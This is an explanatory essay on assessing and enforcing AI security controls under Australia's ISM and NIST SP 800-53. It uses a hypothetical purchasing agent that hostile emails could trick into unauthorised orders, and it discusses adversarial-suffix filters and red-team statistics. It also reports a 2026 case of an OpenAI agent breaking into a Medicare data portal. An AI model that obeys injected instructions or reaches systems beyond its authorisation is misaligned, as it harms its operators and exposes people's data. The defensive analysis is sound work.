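By dates alone, Australia's method has been far faster. Between the concept paper in August 2025 and the end of September 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate changed its AI controls in five releases and added at least 25. It published several controls on AI agents about four months after the joint guide of May 2026. NIST has worked on its overlays for almost 16 months without issuing a public draft of any, and the overlay for agents comes last.

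The comparison is a little unfair to NIST. It asked for public comments on the concept paper and the outline, and it plans to do so for each draft, which takes time but may catch problems such as the one with SI-03(08). In the meantime, American agencies could apply AC-06 and the rest of the catalogue to AI. Any agency could write a two-page overlay for its own AI agents in a month, so the delay probably has more to do with NIST's process and resources than with the overlay format.

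NIST has published other work on agents more quickly. In October, NIST, the National Security Agency and CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), which sets out ten voluntary practices for incidents in which AI agents take significant, uninstructed actions that compromise their operator's controls. The practices include checking that monitoring works, shutting down undesired activity and notifying the government. They are mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, although the agencies note that they may also suit organisations that deploy such agents. An American agency with a purchasing agent could therefore find some new federal advice on responding when the agent misbehaves, but no overlay for setting it up.

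The delay also affects the overlays' content. The outline's attack codes come from the March 2025 edition of NIST's taxonomy. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin et al., 2026), released on 9 November 2026 with comments due by 18 December, is a draft successor to that edition. According to NIST's bulletin (2026), the draft focuses on attacks on agentic systems and has a new index for them. NIST may have to redo part of its mapping before it publishes the first overlay, but the overlay for agents will start from a better list of attacks than it would have a year earlier.

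### Who can make an overlay binding

"Organizations are not required to use the provided overlays," NIST writes, and they may adopt as many or as few of the suggestions as they like. This holds even for a federal agency that must apply the moderate baseline. The agency must carry out RA-05 because that control is in the baseline, but it chooses the scanning frequency itself, and the overlay only suggests how to choose. The baseline does not require the agency to select any of the six sample controls outside it.

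The overlay isn't binding until someone with authority over the agency or the system adopts it. A department could require by policy that all its AI systems follow the predictive AI overlay. An authorising official could also impose it on one system, by refusing to approve the résumé model's security plan until it includes a scan after every significant model change. Once that requirement is in the approved plan, the assessor tests the system against it, and a missed scan becomes a finding the official must address.

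NIST wrote much of the added discussion as suggestions, so adopting the text word for word would not make those parts mandatory. For example, it recommends that organisations "consider" assigning unique identities to automated services, which an agency could satisfy by considering the idea and deciding against it. To require these identities, an official would have to change "consider assigning" to "assign" in the agency's own policy.

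## Whether an assessor can test an AI control

Changing "consider assigning" to "assign" gives an assessor a requirement to check. The assessor still needs a method, and a second assessor using it on the same system should reach the same answer. AI controls vary widely in how well they can be tested this way. An assessor can check some by doing little more than reading a list, while others describe an outcome that nobody yet knows how to guarantee.

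### Statements, evidence and verdicts

NIST (2022) sets out the American method in SP 800-53A, *Assessing Security and Privacy Controls in Information Systems and Organizations*. The assessor divides a control into determination statements and finds each one either "satisfied" or "other than satisfied". A control that requires an organisation to scan its servers every week and fix the weaknesses it finds contains at least two statements, because the organisation could run the scans and ignore the results.

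The assessor then collects evidence in three ways, which NIST calls examine, interview and test. Examining means studying documents, settings or records, and interviewing means questioning staff. Testing means operating part of the system under set conditions and comparing what it does with what it should do. The three methods can produce different results. For example, the security plan may state that the purchasing agent cannot approve orders, and the technician may sincerely confirm it, but the assessor may still be able to approve an order using the agent's account.

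The Australian Signals Directorate's *Essential Eight assessment process guide* (2022) ranks evidence in four grades. Evidence is "excellent" if it comes from a simulated activity that shows whether a control works, "good" if it comes from looking at the settings on the system itself, "fair" if it is a screenshot or report of those settings, and "poor" if it is a written policy or a verbal assurance. The guide does not cover the AI controls, which are outside the Essential Eight, but its grades suit them well.

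The guide also gives assessors more verdicts than NIST's two. They can record that an organisation meets a control's objective by other means ("alternate control"), or that they could not see enough to judge ("no visibility"). "No visibility" may be common for AI, because a department's assessor can rarely inspect a model that runs on a vendor's servers.

### The agent register, statement by statement

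ISM-2135, on the contents of the AI agent register, lists nine separate items in five bullet points. The agent's owner and business purpose share a bullet, for example, but an entry could name the owner and omit the purpose. The control also covers "each AI agent", which adds a statement that the register is complete. The table groups the statements and gives one way to check each.

| Statement to decide | Examine | Interview | Test |
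|---|---|---|---|
| Every AI agent has an entry | Bills from AI vendors and lists of projects | Ask teams what they have built or switched on | Compare the register with active accounts and records of calls to AI models |
| Each entry has a unique identifier | Look for blanks and duplicates | Not needed | Not needed |
| Each entry gives an owner and a business purpose | Read the entry | Ask the owner to confirm both | Compare the purpose with a week of logged actions |
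| Each entry lists the agent's identities | Compare with the department's directory | Ask the technician about trial and backup copies | Trace logged actions back to a listed identity |
| Each entry lists accounts and credentials | Compare with the credential store | Ask who can cancel them | Cancel the listed credentials in a trial copy and see whether the agent stops |
| Each entry lists tools, permissions and data repositories | Read the settings of each connected system | Ask what access the agent has gained since launch | Try an unlisted action from the agent's account in a trial copy |

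For the purchasing agent, most of this would take an afternoon. The assessor reads the register entry, and the head of procurement confirms that they are the owner. The technician then mentions that a trial copy of the agent has its own identity, which is missing from the entry. According to the Australian Signals Directorate's *Guidelines for system access* (2026), the register should list all of an agent's identities, including those on different platforms or in different environments. The entry therefore does not satisfy the statement on identities until someone adds the missing one.

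Next, the assessor uses the agent's account in a copy of the finance system and tries to edit a supplier's bank details. If the edit goes through and the register doesn't list that permission, the entry is wrong and the department fails the statement. If the register does list it, the department passes because the record is accurate, even though the agent is just as dangerous. The permission breaches ISM-2156, on least privilege, but the register control protects the department only if someone reads the entry, sees the problem and removes the access.

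The Australian Signals Directorate makes a reasonable case for this indirect protection. An organisation that doesn't know which agents it has cannot limit their permissions, find abandoned ones or investigate an incident properly. But unlike the manual's record for human users (ISM-0407), the agent register (ISM-2135) doesn't include who authorised access or when somebody last reviewed it. If an agent's entry listed "edit bank details", an assessor could not tell from the entry whether anyone had approved that permission.

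The sensible reading of "credentials" is that the register entry identifies each credential without containing the secret. Pasting the agent's password into the register would also satisfy the wording, but anyone who stole the file would then have the password.

The hardest thing for an assessor to decide is whether the register is complete. The directorate notes that staff often create agents outside the usual software processes, so the agents most likely to be missing are those the security team doesn't know about. An assessor can't find these agents by sampling entries from the register, because they aren't in it. The assessor has to look elsewhere, such as in vendors' bills, and may still miss an agent that runs under an officer's own login.

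Sampling can also miss errors among the registered agents. If one entry in 20 is wrong in a large register, a random sample of 20 entries will include none of the errors about 36% of the time (0.95^20). A department with three agents can check every entry.

### A control that named its technique

As first written, ISM-1924 was about measuring the perplexity of user prompts, or how improbable their wording is. An assessor can easily check this by finding the function in the application's code, submitting harmless gibberish and seeing whether the application flags it.

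Passing this test would not show that the screening works well. In *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity*, Alon and Kamfonas (2023) used GPT-2, an early language model, to measure requests with adversarial suffixes, the strings that the control was meant to catch. These requests had extremely high perplexity, but false positives were a problem across a wide range of ordinary prompts. An application that blocks every high-perplexity request will also block legitimate work, so its owner has to set a threshold. The control did not specify one, and an owner tired of complaints could set it so high that the application flagged almost nothing.

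*Adversarial Suffix Filtering* (2025) describes a newer filter that detects and removes adversarial suffixes before a prompt reaches the model. In its designers' own tests, the filter cut the success rate of leading suffix-generating methods to below 4%, with little effect on the model's ordinary work. Those tests covered only methods that already existed. Like perplexity screening, the filter would probably miss the plain-English line about 400 laptops.

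A control that names a technique can become outdated when attackers move to methods that the technique does not catch. The control can also make a department with a better filter appear to fail because it does not use the one named. An "alternate control" verdict would solve this second problem, but only if the assessor is willing to judge whether the substitute is as good.

The Australian Signals Directorate has since dropped perplexity from the control, but its change note does not list the removal. *September 2025 changes* (2025) mentions perplexity when describing the existing control, then lists amendments only to the control's scope and purpose. Revision 1, which took effect that month, does not mention perplexity. In the current wording, applications evaluate user prompts to detect and mitigate "adversarial inputs or suffixes".

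The new wording should last longer, but it is harder to assess. The control sets no minimum detection rate, so a filter that recognised only one known adversarial phrase could satisfy it. Under the ISM's process, the assessor, system owner and authorising officer already agree on the type and extent of testing, so they could also agree in advance on a set of test prompts, a minimum detection rate and a limit on false alarms. However, another department might well choose easier prompts and less demanding thresholds.

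### What makes a model "suitable"

ISM-2117, in the Australian Signals Directorate's *Guidelines for security assurance* (2026), covers the use of "suitable" AI models to help staff detect security events and identify incidents. An assessor can quickly establish that a department's monitoring team uses an AI model. It is harder to establish whether the model is suitable, because the directorate does not define the word.

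Ghaith Kayed, in his article for IDM, proposes that organisations consider factors including a model's technical capability, origin, data handling, access controls, explainability and performance under realistic conditions. He also warns that buying a security product that uses AI does not necessarily show that the control works. His list of factors is sensible, but it does not define what counts as a pass, so one assessor might reject a model that cannot explain its alerts while another accepts it because it catches more attacks.

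Official advice narrows the meaning of "suitable" a little. A government advisory, reported in iTnews' *Gov urges agencies to fix security basics before buying into frontier AI*, told agencies that they do not need the most advanced models for effective cyber defence, so a department can defend an older or cheaper model as suitable. The Australian Signals Directorate warns in its guidance on AI in cyber defence that a poorly designed or governed AI system can give attackers a way in, for instance through excessive access or reliance on untrusted inputs. A model that detects attacks very well could therefore still be unsuitable.

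ISM-2122, a related control for software testing, also calls for suitable models. The Australian Signals Directorate refers readers to CyberGym, a website with figures on how often leading models find software vulnerabilities, so an assessor could at least compare a department's model with those figures. The manual's section on monitoring has no such benchmark for ISM-2117.

Other monitoring controls in the ISM also use undefined words, requiring security staff to have "sufficient" tools and to analyse event logs "in a timely manner". Assessors have had years to form a view of what those words mean for an email server, but only since June to do so for AI models. There is also a good reason to leave "suitable" undefined, because any model or score that the directorate named would soon be out of date.

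The department could supply the missing definition in its security plan. The plan might require the model to flag at least 45 of 50 past incidents, raise no more than 20 false alarms a day and run only on servers approved for the data involved. The assessor could test all of these requirements, but would be testing the department against its own standard, which the department could set low enough to meet easily. The judgement about suitability would fall to the authorising officer, who approves the plan before any testing.

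### Keeping outside content from overriding instructions

ISM-2158 comes closest to addressing the purchasing agent's main weakness. It requires the application to treat outside content as untrusted and to prevent that content from changing or overriding system instructions, security policies, access controls, tool permissions and human approval requirements.

An assessor can examine the design to see whether the agent labels, separates and checks incoming emails. The requirement to prevent overriding, however, describes a result, and the Australian Signals Directorate itself warns that such checks cannot guarantee it.

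How far the department can guarantee the result depends on where it enforces each of the five protections. The finance system can hold the agent's permissions and reject any approval that comes from the agent's account. If an email misled the model into requesting an approval, the finance system would still refuse it. The assessor can test this by sending an approval request from the agent's account. One refusal is strong evidence because ordinary software applies the same rule each time. The same is true for access controls, tool permissions and any security policy that software outside the model enforces.

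System instructions don't have this protection, because the model itself has to tell them apart from the email and may follow the email instead. Suppose the instructions are to draft orders only for goods an officer has requested. If the agent drafts the order for 400 laptops, outside content has overridden a system instruction, and the department has failed ISM-2158 as written, even if the purchasing officer rejects the draft and no money is spent.

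An assessor could mark the parts of ISM-2158 on permissions and approval as satisfied, and report the part on system instructions as a measured failure rate. Giving the whole control a single result would hide this difference. But a model that resists nearly every attempt may still occasionally fail, so the assessor has to decide how much testing is enough to measure the failure rate.

### What 300 clean tests show

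Suppose the assessor sends the purchasing agent 300 test emails that contain unauthorised instructions, and the agent follows none of them. The assessor can then conclude only, with the usual 95% confidence, that the agent would follow fewer than about 1% of such emails.

The calculation is short. Let *p* be the chance that any one attempt succeeds. If the attempts are independent, the chance that all *n* of them fail is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

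(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

For 300 tests, this gives a bound of 0.99%. Dividing three by the number of tests gives roughly the same result. The true rate may be far below the bound, or zero, but 300 tests cannot show that.

A 1% rate is less reassuring against someone who can easily keep trying than it is for human error. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, the probability that at least one of 100 independent attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. The next table applies both calculations to test runs of different sizes. Its last column assumes the worst rate consistent with each clean run.

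| Tests, all clean | 95% upper bound on the success rate | Chance of at least one success in 100 attempts at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | Over 99.9% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 95% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 63% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 9.5% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1.0% |

To show that an attacker has at most about a 1% chance of succeeding in 100 attempts, the assessor would need some 30,000 tests without a successful attack. Software can send that many emails to a trial copy of the agent. Writing independent tests is harder, because 300 versions of the same sentence with only the supplier's name changed may amount to little more than one test.

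One successful attempt in 300 tests raises the upper bound on the agent's failure rate only from about 1% to about 1.6%, but on a yes-or-no reading of ISM-2158 it turns a pass into a failure. This gives the system owner a reason to prefer fewer tests, since an agent with a true failure rate of 1% has a 90% chance of passing ten tests but only a 5% chance of passing 300. Because the owner helps to decide how much testing is done, an assessor who reports a pass should also report the number of tests.

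### Attackers who adapt and models that change

The bound applies only to attempts like those in the test. An assessor draws on a collection of known examples, but an attacker can look for others. Attackers can also learn from their failures, which makes later attempts more likely to succeed. The 63% figure does not account for this learning, so it may be too low for a patient attacker.

Averages can mislead here too. A success rate of 1% might mean that every hostile email has a 1% chance of working, or that 1% of them always work and the rest never do. In the second case, an attacker who finds an email that works can use it repeatedly, and perhaps against every other department that bought the same product.

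The department has some advantages over an attacker. An outsider who emails the purchasing agent usually gets no reply showing how close the attempt came, and a hundred strange invoices from one sender ought to attract attention. The monitoring in ISM-2114 and the officer's approval reduce the harm from a single successful attack. A success rate measured on the model alone reflects none of this, so the assessor should test the whole arrangement as well as the model.

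A test result also applies to only one version of the system. If the vendor replaces the model the following week, the 300 clean tests were run on a product that the department no longer uses. Under ISM-2118, in the Australian Signals Directorate's assurance guidelines, organisations carry out vulnerability assessments and penetration tests (authorised attempts to break in) before deploying significant changes and at regular intervals. The control does not specify whether a new model version is a significant change. The joint guidance on agentic AI is broader. According to A&O Shearman's *CISA and ASD's ACSC publish joint guidance on securing agentic AI systems*, it emphasises rigorous testing throughout a system's life, including red-teaming, in which friendly testers try to make the system misbehave.

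The agent register could help an assessor see whether the last test still applies. The Australian Signals Directorate suggests that the register may also record which AI models each agent uses and their versions. But that suggestion is in the explanatory text, not in ISM-2135, so a department can pass without following it.

### Using AI to read the policies

A full assessment covers hundreds of controls, so assessors have an obvious reason to give some of the work to AI. *AI-Assisted Cybersecurity Policy Assessment* (Saha and Shukla, May 2026) measured how well AI does one part of the job, deciding whether an organisation's written policies cover each control.

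The researchers obtained the anonymised security policies of two real organisations, 55 documents and 751 pages in all. Two security researchers checked each organisation's policies against 1,007 controls from SP 800-53 and labelled each control as fully, partially or not covered. They worked separately at first, and their agreement was substantial (Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.76 for one organisation and 0.71 for the other). They mostly disagreed over whether coverage was full or partial, and settled these cases by discussion. The first organisation's policies fully covered only 11% of the controls, and the second's covered 13%.

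Their tool, PACE, divides the policies into short passages and finds those closest in meaning to a control. A language model then assesses how fully the passages cover the control. It identifies any gap and recommends a change, with the supporting passages attached for a reviewer to check. A typical gap is a policy that requires regular access reviews without specifying who does them or how often.

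PACE reached F1 scores of 88.54% and 82.31% for the two organisations when it used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best of eight language models. F1 combines precision (how many of the labels given were right) with recall (how many of the true cases the tool found). The tool mislabelled roughly 94 of the 1,007 controls at the first organisation and 152 at the second. The same model scored only about 50% when it received the controls and policies without a first step to select relevant passages. A full run took just over four hours and cost about $85.

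The results depended heavily on the model. The four smaller models that the researchers ran on their own computers scored between 32% and 49% for the first organisation, and up to 67% for the second. These scores matter to a defence department that cannot send its policies to an outside company. However, all eight models are several generations behind those available in late 2026, so newer ones would probably do better.

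Saha and Shukla are most concerned that the tool will label a partly covered control as fully covered, because this creates false assurance and nobody looks for the gap. The opposite mistake mainly wastes a reviewer's time. An F1 score does not distinguish between the two. The researchers therefore want a professional to make the final judgement. They do not claim that the tool saves auditors time or makes organisations more secure, because they did not measure either.

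A perfect score would not solve the larger problem, which is that PACE assesses only what an organisation has written down. Saha and Shukla stress that a well-documented safeguard may work badly or not exist at all. For the purchasing agent, a tool like this could confirm that the department's policy requires an agent register with all nine items, but it would not discover the unregistered trial copy or the permission to edit bank details. The Australian Signals Directorate's scale rates a written policy as "poor" evidence that a control is effective, and reading the policy more accurately does not change that rating.

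AI may be more useful to assessors for testing than for reading. Under ISM-2119, organisations use suitable AI models to augment vulnerability assessments and penetration tests. A model that could write thousands of varied test emails, and change its approach when one failed, would help assessors run the many tests needed and imitate an adaptive attacker. The assessor would also have to decide whether that model was "suitable".

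### Arguing for an outcome

Some of these difficulties come from requiring a yes-or-no answer. An alternative is the assurance case, a structured argument that a system is safe or secure enough for a particular use. The system's owner states a claim about the outcome, divides it into smaller claims and attaches evidence to each. Engineers have long used assurance cases for hazardous systems such as railways and nuclear plants.

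For the purchasing agent, the main claim might be that no outside email can cause the department to pay for something an officer did not knowingly approve. Several smaller claims would support it:

- The finance system rejects approvals from the agent's account. The evidence is a direct test.
- The agent follows fewer than 1% of hostile instructions of the kinds tested. The evidence is 300 clean attempts on the current model version.
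- Officers notice bad drafts. The evidence is a trial in which someone plants false orders among real ones and counts how many the officers reject.

The case has advantages over a list of verdicts. It can include a failure rate without rounding it to "satisfied". It also shows how the safeguards depend on one another. A 1% failure rate in the model might be acceptable when officers catch nearly all bad drafts, but not when they approve 200 in a morning. A department could also use a better technique than the one a control names, if it could show that the outcome was as good.

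The existing process allows some of this. The authorising officer weighs a system's overall strengths and risks as well as its individual controls. Assessors giving an "alternate control" verdict also judge a safeguard by its objective. The directorate may be moving further in this direction. *ASD evolves Essential Eight, introduces new Essentials series* (Gliddon, 2026) quotes a description of the changes as giving organisations "flexibility in how they implement cybersecurity".

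But an assurance case depends on the honesty of its writer, who usually wants the system approved and can easily collect evidence for a claim without looking for evidence against it. A long, well-written argument can also persuade a busy security chief who would have noticed a plain "not implemented" beside ISM-2156. Two departments' cases may have nothing in common, which makes it hard for a government to compare its agencies. A supplier with 30 government customers might also have to argue its case 30 times.

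An assurance case has the same statistical problem. Its claim about hostile instructions still depends on 300 tests, which don't cover new kinds of attack or later changes to the model. At most, the case makes these limits easier to see, if its author includes them.

Some yes-or-no controls are therefore worth keeping. An assessor can establish without an argument whether a register has an entry for the purchasing agent or whether the agent's account can approve orders. Those checks take little effort, two assessors will usually agree on them, and a missing safeguard is hard to explain away. Assurance cases are better used for what these checks can't settle, such as the system instructions in ISM-2158 or the suitability of a model in ISM-2117.

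The Australian Signals Directorate's guide to assessing the Essential Eight sets a useful limit on when an argument can justify an exception to a control. In one example, the assessor accepts an exception for an organisation that cannot patch a low-risk server but has added strong substitute protections, named someone responsible for the risk and planned to retire the server within two months. In another, the assessor rejects an exception for an organisation that simply accepts the risk of not using multi-factor authentication on a cloud service because it thinks the control is not worth the effort and the complaints. An assurance case for the purchasing agent could meet the same standard if its author stated in advance what would invalidate it, such as one successful approval from the agent's account or the use of an untested model version.

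## What makes a control compulsory

Suppose the assessor finds that the purchasing agent can edit suppliers' bank details. That breaches ISM-2156, which limits an agent to the permissions its purpose requires. But the assessor can't order anyone to fix it, and the manual is only advice. Any duty on the department to act comes from a law, a government policy or an order from an official with the power to give one. A contract can also create a duty, but only for those who sign it.

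### Statutes, policies and directions

Statutes can bind companies and private citizens as well as government departments, but parliaments are slow to pass and amend them. An executive policy is a rule that a government sets for its own organisations. Officials can revise it within months, though it rarely binds anyone outside government. An official direction is an order to take a particular step, such as removing a product from every office computer. It can take effect at once, but an official can issue one only if a statute or policy grants the power to do so.

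A 2026 incident showed why this difference in reach matters. In June an OpenAI agent broke into a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI discovered the breach in August and sent its notice to a public departmental inbox on 10 September, according to The Queenslander's *AI breach prompts leaders to hit refresh on old tech* (2026). The government could order its own departments to replace old systems, and did so that month, but it had no similar power over OpenAI. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* found the timing and method of the company's disclosure inadequate and recommended that the government consider mandatory, time-bound reporting of AI safety incidents. Imposing this duty on private companies would almost certainly require legislation.

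Each of the three instruments can refer to a catalogue of security controls that someone else maintains instead of listing the controls itself. The wording of that reference determines whether later changes to the catalogue apply. A rule that cites the June 2026 release of the ISM covers only the controls in that release. If the rule cites the ISM "as in force from time to time", the agent controls of September 2026 come under it without a vote in parliament or a new decision by a minister.

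A moving reference suits AI because the threats change faster than laws do. But it also lets a technical agency create duties for other people by editing its own manual, sometimes with little consultation. Section 14 of Australia's Legislation Act 2003 limits this. Regulations and similar instruments generally can't adopt a non-legislative document as it changes over time, unless the parent act allows it. The restriction doesn't apply to executive policies because they are not legislative instruments, which helps explain why a policy is a convenient way to make the ISM binding.

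A statute can draw on such documents. Australia's 2023 risk management rules for critical infrastructure, made under the Security of Critical Infrastructure Act 2018, require many operators to follow one of several named frameworks or an equivalent. The options include the Essential Eight at its first maturity level and the 2015 Australian edition of ISO/IEC 27001, so an operator can comply without using the ISM.

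Singapore is extending a similar statutory route to cloud computing. Lee (2026), in *Singapore tightens rules governing critical services sectors to counter AI cyber threats*, reported plans for a legally binding code later that year that would require owners of critical information infrastructure to ensure that their cloud providers have adequate safeguards. The government is using binding rules where a failure could stop essential services, but it left its addendum on AI agents voluntary while practice was still unsettled.

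### From an Australian statute to an ISM control

In Australia, the obligation starts with the Public Governance, Performance and Accountability Act 2013, which does not deal with prompt injection or computers in general. Section 21 requires the head of a non-corporate Commonwealth entity to govern it in a way that is "not inconsistent with the policies of the Australian Government". The PSPF is one of those policies, so a department head who ignored it would risk breaching the act as well as the policy.

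Corporate Commonwealth entities, which are legally separate from the Commonwealth, are outside section 21. The finance minister can apply a government policy to them by an order under section 22. Until that happens, the PSPF is only good practice for such an entity, even if it runs the same purchasing agent as a department.

The Department of Home Affairs publishes several kinds of document under the PSPF, with different force:

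| Document | Must non-corporate entities follow it? | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Annual release | Yes | PSPF Release 2026, including its requirements on AI training |
| Standards and technical manuals | Yes, as far as the release requires | Gateway Security Standard, ISM |
| Direction | Yes | Ban on DeepSeek products |
| Guidelines | No | PSPF Guidelines 2026 |
| Policy advisory | No, unless a requirement elsewhere covers the same step | Advice on frontier AI |

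The guidelines are optional, and Department of Home Affairs' *PSPF Guidelines 2026* (2026) adds that entities need not report whether they follow them. A standard would also be only advice without policy behind it, but the annual release can give it force. Department of Home Affairs' *PSPF Release 2025 and Tranche 2 of the Commonwealth Uplift Policy* (2025), which announced the previous edition, explains that the release "gives authority to" two new standards, on gateways and on systems of government significance.

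### Whether departments must meet every control

Official texts differ on how much of the ISM, one of the framework's technical manuals, is compulsory. *PSPF on a page 2026* (Department of Home Affairs, 2026) states that the framework's standards and manuals "set out additional mandatory requirements for specific areas". Read alone, this suggests that a department must meet every control marked for its system's classification.

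The ISM's own wording about its authority is much looser. Under the introduction to the Australian Signals Directorate's *Information security manual* (2026), an organisation "should be able to demonstrate" that it adheres to the cyber security principles, but it "should consider" the guidelines relevant to each system. The guidelines contain the numbered controls. The manual also lets a system owner tailor the controls and an authorising officer accept the remaining risk, which would make little sense if every control were an absolute duty.

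Earlier PSPF wording fits the looser account. It required entities to apply the ISM's principles throughout a system's life and to base each authorisation on the manual's six-step process. Cyble, a security vendor, says the more recent policy on managing technology also draws on the ISM's principles. The better reading is therefore that a department must use the manual to manage risk but need not implement every control. It has to work through the controls for its system, record what it selects and have the authorising officer approve the result.

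As a result, GOV-08, the principle that makes the board accountable for keeping AI secure and under human supervision, has firmer backing in policy than ISM-2156, which covers an agent's permissions, even though ISM-2156 is far easier to test. Departments must also reach the second maturity level of the Essential Eight, which is closer to a fixed list of safeguards, but that list includes none of the ISM's AI controls.

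If the authorising officer approved the purchasing agent in August 2026, a month before the new controls on agents, those controls would become relevant without a new law or PSPF release. Cybernion interprets requirement 0109 of the 2024 PSPF release as meaning that assessments use the latest ISM. On that reading, the agent would be assessed against the September controls at its next assessment. The department might have to review the agent sooner, because the Australian Signals Directorate lists changes in security policies relating to a system among the events that may call for further risk management. But the ISM's framework sets no general deadline for bringing an approved system up to each new release.

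The last link is the annual report. Non-corporate entities must assess themselves against the PSPF every year, and Department of Home Affairs rules require them to report the result. Home Affairs publishes a list of the PSPF's mandatory requirements and the type of reporting question for each, so the questions follow those requirements and not the ISM's control numbers. The report therefore gives the centre of government an overall view of security but little detail about one agent's permissions. For example, a department could truthfully report that it bases authorisations on the ISM even though its security chief has accepted the risk of leaving ISM-2156 unmet.

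A separate executive policy adds duties specific to AI. The Digital Transformation Agency (2026) set 15 June 2026 as the start date for the first new mandatory requirement in its updated policy on government use of AI, and the rest follow in December. Teams must assess how each proposed use of AI might cause harm, and an impact assessment tool helps them do it. The purchasing agent's owner must therefore follow two policies, one mainly about whether and how the department should use AI, and the other about protecting the system it chooses.

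### The frontier AI advisory

Home Affairs published Policy Advisory 001-2026 shortly before June 2026, and some readers were confused about its status. The Protective Security Policy Framework notice announcing it calls it "official whole-of-government advice" on security in the era of frontier AI (the most advanced models), but also says that entities "must ensure they are appropriately protected" by consistently applying security fundamentals. GovTech Review's *Getting the basics right* (2026) repeated the "must" wording, which makes the advisory look like an order. Digital Watch's *Australia warns of serious frontier AI cyber risks* said the government was "urging" entities to prepare, which is closer to the advisory's real status.

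The title of the Department of Home Affairs' *PSPF Policy Advisory 001-2026* (2026) mostly settles whether it is compulsory. The department's *Protective Security Policy Advisories under the PSPF* defines advisories as guidance products that aim to help entities implement the framework, and the catalogue entry for this one also calls it advice. An advisory therefore creates no new duty. The word "must" in the notice makes sense as a reminder of duties that entities already have under the PSPF.

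A department that ignores the advisory can still breach the PSPF if it neglects a patch that the Essential Eight requires, but it would be in breach even if the advisory had never appeared. Neglecting a step that only the advisory recommends isn't a breach, though it may be unwise and an auditor may ask for the reasons.

The same test applies to the 2025 advisory on using generative AI with OFFICIAL information. The advisory is guidance, although its limits on products sound like rules and a department may make them rules for its own staff.

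### The ban on DeepSeek

Under the Department of Home Affairs' *Protective Security Directions under the PSPF*, the department's secretary may issue a direction to manage a security risk to the government, after considering advice from key technical authorities. The head of each entity "must adhere to any Direction issued".

The secretary used this power on 4 February 2025 against DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company. The Department of Home Affairs' *Direction 001-2025 on DeepSeek Products, Applications and Web Services* (2025) requires entities to prevent the use or installation of the company's products on all government systems and devices, and to remove any they find. A department's head has no choice about whether to act, and an assessor can check most of the result by searching devices and network logs. By comparison, a department that receives Advisory 001-2026 can agree with it and still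 wait until next year to act.

The direction is also much narrower than the advisory. It deals with one company's products and does not cover how to secure other companies' AI systems, so the purchasing agent could comply fully and still approve its own orders.

Even a plain ban can be hard to apply to AI. DeepSeek releases the weights of many of its models, so an Australian vendor could run a copy on its own servers and sell it under another name. The Victorian Government's *Direction on the use of DeepSeek products, applications and web services* covers products that DeepSeek supplies "directly or indirectly", which might include such a copy. A department that wanted to be sure would have to ask its vendor which model the purchasing agent uses. Victoria wrote its own guideline after the federal direction because the PSPF binds Commonwealth entities but not the states.

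Home Affairs had already issued directions on TikTok and would soon issue one on Kaspersky, a Russian security company, but banning products one at a time is slow. In October 2025 it issued Direction 004-2025, which requires entities to follow the Commonwealth Technology Standard, a separate document on products, applications and web services. The direction is linked to the standard in the same way that the PSPF is linked to the ISM. If the department updates the standard, it may not need a new direction for every product.

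### When advice became an order

The Medicare breach led the government to make one piece of AI security advice mandatory within about four months. The frontier AI advisory had already warned that AI makes old, vulnerable systems more dangerous. On 30 September 2026, six days after the prime minister told the public about the breach, the government ordered every department to take stock of its old systems and replace them faster. iTnews' *Home Affairs orders gov-wide 'legacy' system stocktake within six months* reported the six-month deadline for the stocktake. The order is almost certainly Direction 002-2026, which the Department of Home Affairs lists as requiring entities to reduce the risks from vulnerable legacy technology.

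The Queenslander quoted Richard Marles, the acting home affairs minister, as saying, "We can't wait for an old system to fail before replacing it." The government had already issued an order on the subject in July 2024. Direction 002-2024, titled "Technology Asset Stocktake", required entities to identify and actively manage the risks of vulnerable technologies. The 2026 direction may go further, since it presses entities to replace systems as well as list them. But needing a second stocktake within about two years is a reason to doubt that an order alone gets the work done. Departments may have had no money to replace what they found.

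### The American route to SP 800-53

The main American statute, the Federal Information Security Modernization Act of 2014 (FISMA), makes the head of each federal agency responsible for protecting the agency's information in proportion to the harm a compromise could cause. It also requires agencies to comply with the security standards that the commerce secretary issues based on NIST's work.

One of these standards, Federal Information Processing Standard (FIPS) 200, links FISMA to the control catalogue, SP 800-53. It sets minimum requirements in 17 areas, such as access control and incident response, which agencies must meet by applying a suitably tailored baseline from the catalogue to their systems. SP 800-53 describes itself as flexible, but agencies are still required to use it.

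NIST can change the details without going back to Congress. FIPS 200, issued in 2006, gave agencies up to a year to comply fully with later changes to the catalogue and its baselines, which follow public review. The American method is slower than the ISM's quarterly releases, but it sets a deadline for updating existing systems, which is what the owner of the purchasing agent was worried about in September.

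A new SP 800-53 control doesn't automatically bind every agency. If NIST wrote a control against prompt injection but left it out of all three baselines, agencies could select it and an authorising official could insist on it, but FIPS 200 would not compel them to use it. If NIST put the control in the moderate baseline, it would be part of the starting set for many systems. For an agency's AI, the baseline decision could therefore matter more than the decision to write the control.

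FISMA also lets the Department of Homeland Security issue binding operational directives to civilian agencies. CISA, which is part of the department, writes them. In June 2026, *New CISA directive will reshape how agencies prioritize cyber risks, official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) described a planned directive that would make agencies plan first for the most devastating attacks. CISA also co-wrote the joint guide on AI agents, which is advice that civilian agencies may ignore, unlike the directives.

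### National security systems

The civilian rules do not apply to what FISMA calls national security systems. These include systems that are used for intelligence or the command of military forces, form part of a weapon, or handle classified information. They also include systems critical to a military or intelligence mission, except routine administrative and business applications such as payroll and finance.

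If the Pentagon used the purchasing agent to buy office laptops, the agent would therefore probably fall under the civilian standards that apply to other federal systems. The same agent would be a national security system if it read classified orders for aircraft parts, even if its software were identical.

The Committee on National Security Systems, an interagency body, sets the rules for these systems. Its Instruction 1253 directs agencies to use the SP 800-53 catalogue, but with different baselines from NIST's. NIST gives a system one overall rating, the highest of its ratings for potential harm to confidentiality, integrity and availability, while the committee keeps the three ratings separate. An intelligence archive might need very strong protection against leaks but tolerate a day offline, and separate ratings let its owner choose controls accordingly.

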